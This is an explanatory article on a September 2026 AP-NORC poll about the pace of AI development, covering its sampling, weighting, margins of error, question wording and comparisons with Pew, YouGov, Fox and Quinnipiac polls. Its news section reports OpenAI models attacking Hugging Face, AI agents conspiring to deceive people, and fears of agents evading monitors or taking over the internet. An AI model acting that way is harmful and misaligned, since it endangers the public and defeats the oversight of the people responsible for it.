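# The October 2026 AP-NORC poll on the speed of AI development

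## What the poll is and when it was taken

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults across the United States between September 24 and 28, 2026, in a national survey that asked about artificial intelligence. It published the AI results on October 8, less than four weeks before the midterm congressional elections. The result that made the headlines was that 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, while 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow.

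The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and NORC at the University of Chicago, a research institution, run the center and paid for the poll. AP-NORC (2026) lists no other funder. AP reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026) covered the results in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, which other outlets reprinted. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) is one of those reprints, not a separate poll.

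### The questions

The questions on AI were part of a longer interview. Over the same five days, AP-NORC also asked people whether the country was heading in the right direction, and what they thought of President Donald Trump's performance overall, on the economy and on immigration. 73% thought the country was heading in the wrong direction, and 31% approved of the way Trump was doing his job, lower than any earlier figure the center lists for either of his terms. People who are that unhappy in general may be more likely to say that a new technology is going badly too, and the published percentages can't be used to separate general unhappiness from views on AI.

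On AI itself the center asked five groups of questions, which Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarized in AP-NORC's own release:

- whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace;
- how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI, among them keeping AI under human control, protecting US workers, limiting environmental harm, growing the economy, promoting innovation and competing with countries such as China;
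- whether people approve of Trump's handling of AI;
- which party they trust to do a better job on AI, if either;
- whether they have used AI, or plan to, for information about the coming election, from learning about a candidate to finding out how to register.

The results AP-NORC released don't include people's reasons for thinking AI is developing too fast. But in the AP story, Ortutay and Sanders go straight from the 64% to one particular reason, the risk that powerful models "could evade human control and hurt humanity", and to the companies building "frontier AI models". Both phrases come from a specialist debate, and many respondents may never have used either.

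### "Frontier AI" and losing human control

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, uses the usual name for the companies that build these systems, "frontier labs". They include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Most of the AI that people use every day, such as spam filters and film recommendations, is far from the frontier. The worry about control concerns frontier systems because new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear in them first.

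"Losing human control" covers outcomes of varying severity. In mild cases, an AI system does something its operators did not want, and they notice and shut it down. In more serious cases, the system evades the people monitoring it, or spreads to so many computers that nobody can easily stop it. In the most serious case, AI systems much more capable than any human pursue their own goals and people never regain control. Some researchers think everyone could die if that happened.

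By September 2026 there were real cases of this. In July, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), also an AP story, describes a series of hacks in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) showed that they can conspire to deceive people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which builds such systems, took the July attack as a warning. He wrote that he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more if nobody put the necessary guardrails in place.

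The argument that faster development makes AI harder to control rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test whether it does what they intend. Researchers use the term alignment for getting a model's actions to match human values and intentions. If models do more of the work of building their successors, new models will arrive faster, but the people who check them will work at about the same speed. At some point, the lab would depend on systems that nobody has examined properly. Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, along with the July attack, as a reason to slow down.

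Someone can follow each step of this argument and still doubt that the danger is close. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described the risks of AI as overblown. A person who tells an interviewer that AI should stay under human control may not have any of this in mind. Ortutay and Sanders quote three members of the public with different concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries first about self-driving trucks taking his job. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, talks about children and privacy. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, thinks AI can make people lazy, but says the speed "doesn't really bother me". Only Theusch comes close to the fear of losing control, when he refers to the film *Terminator*. Three people can't represent all 2,140, but they show that people can give the same answer for many different reasons.

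### The news before and during the interviews

The interviews began a little over two weeks after the first of several alarming stories. On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it is under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

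Coxon's resignation letter stayed in the news because of a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was remaining there. Hubinger wrote the next day that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

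*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12, arguing that the industry needs to pace the development of new models. About an hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Musk's support was surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown.

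None of them proposed stopping development. Altman said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Amodei's most concrete proposal was to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops to watch a lab's safety practices from within. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed. Amodei's plan for agreements between countries began with the easiest, a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for models that can build improved versions of themselves.

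Ortutay and Sanders later summarized this as leaders calling for a slowdown "so that government regulation can catch up", which describes Amodei's position reasonably well but oversimplifies the others'. Altman welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before acting. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model is fit for release, and preferred to have competitors test each other's models.

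Other executives disagreed in public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and Huang said "we don't need any new laws", as Huamani reported. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture (an industry shaping rules to suit itself) or an election-season stunt. The other objection was competition from China, which Amodei had partly conceded in his essay. He wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones before the Chinese projects pull ahead.

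Trump took the opponents' side. On Sunday, September 13, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. In a series of social media posts on Monday, September 14, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (large buildings full of computers that run AI) that pleased only China. AP-NORC began its interviews ten days after those posts. By then, Republicans could have heard a president of their own party dismiss the fear outright, although the people who build AI had publicly endorsed it.

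Another story broke on Monday, September 28, the last of AP-NORC's five days of interviewing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Very few respondents can have seen the news before they answered. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays the Journal's report, went online at 6:34 p.m. Eastern time that Monday. Even if the Journal published its report some hours earlier, anyone who answered between Thursday and Sunday could not have known.

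Trump announced his AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4, as the Washington Examiner reported that month in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. AP-NORC had finished its interviews six days earlier, so respondents did not have the task force in mind when they answered questions about Trump's handling of AI, though people who read the results on October 8 may well have.

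The poll cannot show whether the events of early September produced the 64%. All the interviews came after Coxon's resignation and Trump's posts, so there is no earlier group to compare them with, and AP-NORC released no result on whether respondents had followed any of this news or whether it changed their minds. AP-NORC has asked whether the country is heading in the right direction since at least June 2017, so September's figure of 26% can be compared with July's, which was the same. But neither Labow nor Ortutay and Sanders give an earlier figure for the question on the speed of AI. The 64% could be a jump that followed two bad weeks for the industry's reputation, or it could be roughly what AP-NORC would have found in the spring.

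## How 2,140 interviews stand for the whole country

AP-NORC drew the 2,140 people in its September poll from AmeriSpeak, a standing group of survey takers that NORC has been building since October 2014. AmeriSpeak is a probability-based panel, which means NORC picks households at random, mostly from a list it built to represent nearly the whole US household population, and invites them to join. Nobody can join without an invitation, so NORC knows what chance each household had of getting one. All the later calculations depend on knowing that chance, which is unknown when people volunteer for surveys on a website.

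AP-NORC publishes a methods statement for each poll, and the procedure hardly changes from month to month. *Survey Methodology* (2026), the statement for the July poll, is a good guide to the steps, but its response figures come from a different set of 1,165 interviews, and September's figures will have differed somewhat.

### From a list of addresses to a panel

NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes how NORC's statisticians built the list. They divided the country into 1,917 areas, each a metropolitan area, a county or a group of counties. They included the 38 largest areas automatically and chose 88 of the others at random. Inside these areas they picked 1,514 neighborhoods and listed the homes there from the Postal Service's delivery records. In the 123 neighborhoods where the records were poor, staff listed the homes in person.

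The finished list has almost 3 million households and represents about 97% of the US household population. It has no households in Alaska, Iowa, North Dakota or Wyoming, so since 2016 NORC has added addresses in those states straight from the postal records. The list misses people whose only address is a P.O. box and some people in newly built homes. People in prisons and nursing homes don't count as part of the household population.

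NORC recruits in two stages. First it mails households postcards and an information package, and telephones those whose numbers it has. About 6% of households join. Then it randomly selects roughly one in five of the households that did not respond, sends them a FedEx package with a bigger reward, and has an interviewer visit in person. About 28% of those households join.

NORC's recruitment rate is higher than the share of invited households that join, because it gives extra weight to those that join after a follow-up. Suppose NORC writes to 100 households and six join straight away. NORC then follows up about 19 of the other 94, chosen at random, and about five of those join. In all, 11 of the 100 have joined, which is close to what happened in 2015, when NORC recruited about 7,000 households from around 60,000 addresses. But the 19 represent all 94, so NORC counts each of the five late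 joiners as about five households. That makes the rate 6% plus 28% of the other 94%, or about 32%. NORC reports 32.9% for the years in which it did a full follow-up. The 24.9% that AP-NORC gave in July is lower, probably because it also covers 2019 and 2020, when no interviewers went to people's doors.

NORC found that people who join in the second stage tend to be more conservative than those who join early, more likely to go to church, less interested in current events and less knowledgeable about science. This follow-up also reaches more young, Black, Hispanic and low-income people, and more renters. A panel of early joiners alone would have had too many people who follow the news, a problem for a poll on AI taken in the same month as Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Follow-up households make up about a third of the active panel.

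### Drawing one month's sample

AP-NORC asks its questions on the AmeriSpeak Omnibus, a monthly survey that several clients share. For a typical national survey, NORC sorts its panel members into 48 groups by race and ethnicity (three categories), age (four), education (two) and sex (two), then draws people at random from each group.

If two panel members live in the same household, NORC picks only one. NORC also favors people who were not in the previous survey, according to its methods report for an earlier project (NORC, 2024). In one omnibus survey, it left out anyone it had already picked that week. Panel members still get two or three invitations a month on average, which means many of the people who answered the AI questions will have had a lot of practice answering surveys.

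NORC invites people by email or telephone, offers them a small payment, and interviews them in English or Spanish. In July, 1,112 people answered on the web and 53 by telephone. September's poll also used both methods, but Labow does not say how many people answered by each.

Then NORC removes careless interviews. In July it removed 83, about one for every fourteen it kept. It removes people who skipped at least half the questions, people who finished in less than a third of the median time, and people who "straight-lined" every grid, meaning they gave the same answer for every item in each list. The last rule is fairly lenient, because someone who ticked "very important" for every aim of AI policy without reading the list would stay in if they took more care over the other grids.

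In July, 29.7% of the panel members whom NORC invited completed the survey. Multiplying that by the recruitment rate gives the cumulative response rate:

24.9% × 29.7% = 7.4%

This is low even by NORC's standards. NORC expects 40% to 70% of invited members to take part in an AmeriSpeak survey, and it expects a cumulative response rate of 12% to 18%. AP-NORC leaves its surveys open for only about five days, which probably explains some of the difference.

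The 7.4% is also higher because it excludes people who joined the panel and later left. NORC counted them as nonresponse until 2025, when it stopped so that its figures would be comparable with those of other panels. It thinks the industry's rule is wrong and is pushing to change it. Also in 2025, NORC began to retire members who had ignored their last ten invitations and had not answered anything for six months. Retired members no longer get routine invitations, which raises the completion rate even if no more people answer.

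### Weighting

The people who complete a survey never match the population exactly, so NORC gives some people's answers more weight than others'. Each person's weight starts from their chance of selection. Someone who had one chance in 50,000 of being in the sample stands for 50,000 people. NORC then adjusts for those who did not reply. If a quarter of the invited members in some group answered, each of their answers counts four times as much.

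In the last step, called raking, NORC scales the weights until the sample has the right age distribution, then does the same for sex, education, and so on. Each correction slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the computer repeats the cycle until all the distributions match at once. For July, AP-NORC used a large government household survey to match its sample to the population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, and education. It also matched the sample to the final results of the 2024 presidential election, for both turnout and choice of candidate.

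Raking can produce a few enormous weights, and then a handful of people could swing the result. To prevent this, NORC looks for the set of weights that makes the following sum as small as possible while still matching the population totals:

Σ D(wᵢ, dᵢ) + γ Σ D(wᵢ, w̄)

Here dᵢ is a person's weight before raking, wᵢ is the final weight, w̄ is the average weight, and D measures how far apart two weights are. If γ is zero, the final weights stay as close as possible to the starting ones. A larger γ pulls the weights toward the average, which makes the results steadier but loses some of the correction for unequal chances of selection. NORC tries to keep γ as small as it can.

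The match to the 2024 vote matters most for this poll because AP-NORC interviewed far more Democrats (1,066) than Republicans (669), counting people who lean toward a party with that party. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI is developing too fast (76% against 54%), so without the match, their larger numbers could have pushed up the 64%.

A poll that reaches too many members of one party can still give an accurate result if its answers are weighted. As a simplified example, suppose a country is half Democratic and half Republican, and a poll reaches 60 Democrats for every 40 Republicans. With the real percentages, 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, the unweighted result would be 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 54, or about 67%. Giving each Democrat a weight of 50/60 and each Republican a weight of 50/40 changes the result to 65%, which is correct for that country. Even without weighting,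 the error would have been only about two points.

AP-NORC's June poll is a real and more extreme case. AP-NORC interviewed far more Jewish adults than a random draw would have produced, so that it could report on them separately. They gave 1,022 of the 3,040 interviews, according to June's *Survey Methodology* (AP-NORC, 2026). That month's topline lists 1,706 Democrats and 878 Republicans, almost two to one (AP-NORC, 2026). AP-NORC then weighted Jewish adults back down to their true share of the population. Trump's approval rating came out at 37%, the same as in May. If the surplus of Democrats had skewed the total, approval should have dropped.

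Weighting to past vote differs from weighting to party, though. Someone who voted for Trump in 2024 and now identifies as an independent counts as a Trump voter when NORC sets the weights and as an independent when AP-NORC reports the results. That is reasonable, since people do change parties. But while the weights can ensure that the sample has the right share of Trump voters, they can't ensure that the Trump voters who answer surveys have the same opinions as those who don't.

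### The margin of sampling error

AP-NORC reports a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. If it repeated the poll many times with different random samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 2.9 points of the figure it would get by interviewing everyone the same way.

For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and the same weight, the margin depends only on the number of interviews and the result itself. It is widest when opinion is split 50–50:

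1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

The published margin is larger, mainly because the weights are unequal. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on who those people are. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise a result's variance above that of a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect here is (2.9 / 2.1)², or about 1.9. AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews therefore have about as much chance error as a simple random sample of 1,140.

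The same sum works for each party group. The interviews and published margins below are AP-NORC's, and the other columns follow from them.

| Group | Interviews | Published margin | Margin for a simple random sample | Design effect | Worth in simple random interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,140 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | 1.9 | about 1,140 |
| Democrats, with leaners | 1,066 | ±4.3 | ±3.0 | 2.1 | about 520 |
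| Republicans, with leaners | 669 | ±4.7 | ±3.8 | 1.5 | about 435 |
| Independents, others, no answer | 405 | ±6.6 | ±4.9 | 1.8 | about 220 |

AP-NORC interviewed 59% more Democrats than Republicans, but its results for Democrats are only slightly more precise. Results for independents are the least precise. If the poll reports 60% among them, the true figure could easily be 54% or 66%. The gap between two groups has a wider margin of error than either group's own result, which matters when comparing the parties' views on the speed of AI development.

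The margin of error shrinks as a result moves away from 50%. It is about 2.8 points for the 64% who said "too fast", which gives a range of roughly 61% to 67% from chance alone, and about 1.6 points for the 8% who said "too slow". These margins are approximate because the design effect differs a little from question to question, but chance in sampling could not plausibly account for the "too fast" majority.

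A design effect of 1.9 is fairly high but within the limit of 2 that NORC aims for. July's figures give a design effect of about 1.7. It was 1.68 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability-based online panel. It was much smaller in Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026), which interviewed 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13 and gave a margin of error of 2 points, barely more than the 1.9 points for a simple random sample of that size.

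The likely explanation is how the pollsters pick people. Under ABC News's polling standards, panel members with larger weights are more likely to be selected, so the sample is closer to the country's makeup from the start and needs less correction. At AmeriSpeak, households that joined only after a follow-up start with weights about five times as large as those of other households. Some of the extra width in AP-NORC's margin therefore comes from including reluctant people, and a narrower margin in another poll does not prove that its sample is better.

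### What the margin leaves out

The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It does not cover the effect of a question's wording, or the possibility that people who answer surveys think differently from people who don't. For that second problem there is a simple formula, in which r is the response rate:

error = (1 − r) × (result among people who answered − result among people who didn't)

If people who answer the poll are five points more likely to say "too fast" than people of the same age, education and past vote who don't, the published 64% is about 4.6 points too high, which is more than the official margin of error. Nearly the whole difference ends up in the published figure when the response rate is 7.4%, as in July.

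By the same formula, the true figure would be 50% only if about 49% of the people who didn't answer thought AI is developing too fast, 15 points lower than among those who did. That difference is about two-thirds of the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, and it would have to remain even after NORC matched the sample on past vote. A difference that large is possible, but there is no evidence of one. "Most adults" is therefore a safe description of the result, though the exact figure could be several points off in either direction.

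Weighting corrects for differences between respondents and the population in the traits it uses. If young people answer less often and also think differently about AI, counting each young respondent more will correct most of the resulting error. Weighting does much less for traits it leaves out, and AP-NORC's list of weighting traits for July does not include interest in the news, trust in institutions or comfort with technology.

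The best evidence on such traits comes from NORC's comparison of early and late joiners. In the surveys it examined, adding the late joiners cut the total absolute bias by 5 to 21 percentage points on average. NORC runs the panel and did this research itself, so it has an interest in the result. If reluctant people differ from willing ones, the households that turned away the interviewer at the door may differ even more, and the sample doesn't include them.

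The panel also answers mostly online, which could matter more for AI than for most subjects. About 95% of active members prefer the web. NORC offers telephone interviews for people who have no internet access or dislike using it, but if July's proportions held in September, only about 100 of the 2,140 interviews were by telephone. People who avoid computers may well be warier of AI than average, which would make the 64% figure too low. But the figure could be too high if people who ignore the news haven't heard warnings that AI is moving dangerously fast, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

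AmeriSpeak includes many people who don't use AI for personal activities. In a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults for NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 38% said they never used it this way. But all the respondents came from AmeriSpeak, so the figure can't show whether the panel's share of non-users matches the country's.

A better check would be a survey that doesn't depend on an online panel, such as the one the nonpartisan Pew Research Center uses to set benchmarks for party and religion. Pew Research Center (2026) mailed households a letter with two $1 bills visible through the envelope and sent reminders to those that did not respond. SSRS (2026), the firm that did the fieldwork, got a response rate of 30%, and 2,694 of the 5,511 respondents filled in a paper questionnaire. Asking about the speed of AI development this way would reach many people whom AP-NORC misses. It would also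 be slow, because Pew's fieldwork ran from January 30 to June 18, while AP-NORC was trying to measure opinion in a single week of September.

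## The question on speed, and what other polls found

Four other 2026 polls of Americans included almost the same question about the speed of AI as AP-NORC's. Across all five, the share who said "too fast" ranged from 59% to 71%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in wording, answer choices and samples.

### What AP-NORC asked

AP-NORC asked about "AI technology in the U.S.", as Labow puts it, while the other pollsters asked about AI in general. The difference could affect people's answers. Someone who wants the US to stay ahead of China might think AI is developing very quickly worldwide and still say that American AI is developing too slowly.

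The word "developing" can also mean different things. Researchers take it to mean that labs are building more capable models, while many other people may take it to mean that AI is being used in more phones, schools and workplaces. The truck driver and the teacher in the AP story talked about something closer to the latter.

The three published figures, 64%, 27% and 8%, add up to 99%, leaving about 1% for people who skipped the question or said they didn't know. AP-NORC therefore almost certainly did not list "don't know" as an answer, which would fit its usual practice. When AP-NORC (2025) asked in September 2025 whether the country was heading in the right or the wrong direction, fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The Economist/YouGov (2026), a poll YouGov runs for the magazine, asked nearly the same question in May 2026 but listed "not sure" as an answer, and 10% chose it. People are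 much more likely to say they have no opinion when that is one of the listed answers.

### How the list of answers changes the result

In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested effects like this by giving different versions of a question to random parts of the same sample. In one experiment, some people were asked whether divorce should be easier or harder to get, while others could also choose to keep the law as it was. Their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) reports that offering a middle answer typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The people it attracted came from both sides in roughly equal proportion, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed.

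AP-NORC offered a middle answer, and 27% of respondents chose it. If it had not, and those people had split between "too fast" and "too slow" in the same eight-to-one ratio as everyone else, 24 of the 27 points would have gone to "too fast". The headline figure would have been 88% without any change in opinion.

The order of the answers also matters. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin showed in 1987 that people who read a long list tend to pick items near the top, while people who hear the answers read aloud tend to favor the last ones. AP-NORC usually guards against this by giving half the sample the answers in reverse order, as it did in *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey from July and August. Each half may still favor the answers it saw first, but the two errors roughly cancel out. However, if the answers run from "too fast" through "about right" to "too slow", reversing them leaves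 "about right" in the middle for everyone, so the method can't correct for any effect of that position.

Schuman and Presser found that an explicit "don't know" option often drew about an extra fifth of the sample. YouGov nearly repeated this experiment on AI in 2026, probably unintentionally. Between May 9 and 11, it asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers. Of these respondents, 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow. This poll is the source of the 71% figure, which YouGov (2026) reported in its own article.

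Less than three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" This poll had a fourth answer, "don't know", which 12% chose. The shares for the other three answers were all lower than in the earlier poll, at 65% for "too quickly", 22% for "about the right pace" and 1% for "too slowly".

The share of people who said "too quickly" was six points lower in May, at 65%, and the new option is the obvious explanation for most of that drop. Leaving out the people who said "don't know" leaves 88% of the sample, and 74% of them said "too quickly". That is slightly higher than the first poll's 71%, and each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so there is no sign that opinion changed. The comparison isn't as clean as an experiment, because the wording of the question changed as well as the answers, and YouGov (2026) calls the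 two questions "similar" rather than the same.

### AP-NORC and Pew

The same problem affects the most obvious comparison for AP-NORC's result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that, between February 17 and 23, 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% said they were not sure. AP-NORC found in September that 64% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Given the share who were not sure in Pew's poll, the similar figures do not establish that opinion stayed the same through seven months of hacks, warnings and resignations.

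If we count only people who gave an opinion, Pew's figure becomes

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 63 / 84 = 75%

AP-NORC's figure on the same basis is 64 / 99, or 65%. A rise of one point has turned into a fall of ten.

That fall isn't reliable either, because the calculation assumes that unsure people would have answered like everyone else if Pew had pushed them to choose. They would probably have said "too quickly" less often. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers a March telephone survey of 1,397 adults, offers slight evidence for this. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

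In YouGov's two May polls, the share answering "too fast" was six points lower when "don't know" was an option, and the other two answers were down six points combined. As a rough guess, then, perhaps half of those who are unsure would say "too fast" if they had to choose. Adding half of Pew's 16% who were unsure to the 63% who said "too fast" gives 71%, the same as in YouGov's poll without a "don't know" option and seven points higher than AP-NORC's 64%.

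For opinion to have been the same in February and September, the 16 points of unsure respondents in Pew's poll would have had to split into one for "too fast", eight for "about right", six for "too slow" and one for people who skipped the question. The eight points for "about right" are believable, since the middle answer is an easy choice for someone with no strong view. But only 2 in 84 of the people who gave Pew an opinion thought AI was advancing too slowly, so it isn't believable that 6 in 16 of the undecided thought so.

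The missing "not sure" option probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two polls. The phrase "in the U.S." may have drawn more "too slow" answers from people thinking about China. Some people may also have changed their minds. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were clearly less likely to say "too fast" than Republicans in either of YouGov's May polls, and AP-NORC interviewed people after Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax.

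The fifth poll makes the comparison even harder. In January, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, 33% that the pace was right and 6% that it was too slow, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the sample was 1,005 registered voters, most of whom spoke to a live interviewer by telephone. The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

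| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | Right pace | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January 23–26 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
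| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

Differences between these polls are weak evidence of any change in worry about the speed of AI. AP-NORC's 64% would suggest growing worry if compared with Fox's 59%, but falling worry if compared with YouGov's 71%. Even the last column jumps by 15 points between January and February, and it is very unlikely that so many Americans changed their minds in four weeks. The polls agree that a clear majority thinks AI is moving too fast and that very few people want it to move faster. AP-NORC's 8% is the highest figure any of them found for "too slow".

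### What "too fast" can mean

"Too fast" means faster than something else, and none of these five questions specifies what. AI could be moving faster than lawmakers can write rules for it, researchers can make it safe, or workers and families can adapt. A person might believe one of these and reject the others.

Many people do think that regulation is behind. In a survey from February and March by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll the figure was 74%, up from 69% in April 2025. RealClearPolling wrote of Fox's poll that voters think AI is moving "too fast for the government to properly regulate it", but this combines two findings, that 59% said AI was moving too quickly and that 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate it. Many voters may have connected the two, but the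 percentages alone can't show that. RealClearPolling also treats a fall in confidence from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026 as a trend, but a three-point change between samples of this size could easily be chance.

The comparison with safety work is closest to what Amodei and Coxon were arguing about. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an online poll of 1,277 adults that Ipsos conducted for the news agency over four days ending on September 20. In it, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent the technology from causing serious harm to society. "Serious harm" could include anything from mass unemployment to a cyberattack, so even this result doesn't establish that people were thinking of the loss of human control.

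Most of the people who say "too fast" don't seem to hold the most extreme form of that fear. In the YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed that "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die," and 50% disagreed. Even if everyone who agreed also said "too quickly", at least 43% of adults said "too quickly" without agreeing with the statement. That is about two-thirds of the "too quickly" group. But the statement is absolute, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten would be right to disagree with it.

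Worry about jobs can't explain the whole majority either. In YouGov's earlier May poll, 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs that they and their families depend on, while 71% said AI was moving too fast. So at least 20% of adults thought it was moving too fast without being much worried about their own family's jobs. YouGov also found that adults under 30 were the most worried about those jobs but the least likely to say "too fast".

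Some people may feel that the world is changing faster than they were ready for. The Quinnipiac University Poll came closest to measuring this by asking people how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. In response, 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast.

Quinnipiac's question measures surprise, which AP-NORC's does not, so the difference between that 51% and AP-NORC's 64% doesn't show that alarm has grown by 13 points since March. A patient who hopes that AI will find a cure may be surprised by its progress and delighted. Hubinger, who works on AI safety, might say that the pace is about what he expected and still be very worried. In a Pew poll a month before Quinnipiac's, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, which suggests that at least one adult in eight thinks the pace is too fast without being surprised by it.

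### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

People who say that AI is developing too fast haven't said what anyone should do about it. They might want companies to build models more slowly, or they might want Congress to pass laws more quickly or schools to retrain workers so that everyone else can catch up. They might also think that nothing can be done, since other countries would carry on regardless.

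Several polls have asked directly about slowing AI development. In the Reuters poll, which ended four days before AP-NORC began interviewing, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. About a third gave neither answer. The question did not mention any downside, such as losing a lead over China or waiting longer for a new medicine. On a question in the same poll that did mention competition, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to keep a lead over other countries.

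The Quinnipiac University Poll, which the university pays for, offered four answers about what American AI companies should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The combined 77% is far more than the 55% who told Reuters that slowing down would be good, which shows how much the answer options matter. Reuters asked about a single proposal, and people with doubts about it could stay neutral. Quinnipiac offered both slowing down and stopping, and the option to stop included a reason and an end point.

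CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results fit that description, since more people chose slowing down than stopping. But 30% is a lot of support for stopping, which neither Amodei nor Altman had proposed.

Support for a halt looks much higher in a survey from the year before. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters backed slow and heavily regulated development. The two figures total well over 100%, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both, even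 though one policy would halt the work and the other would let it continue. When people can support each idea separately, many will say yes to anything that sounds careful. In Quinnipiac's poll, where respondents had to choose between stopping and slowing down, most of those who wanted restraint chose to slow down.

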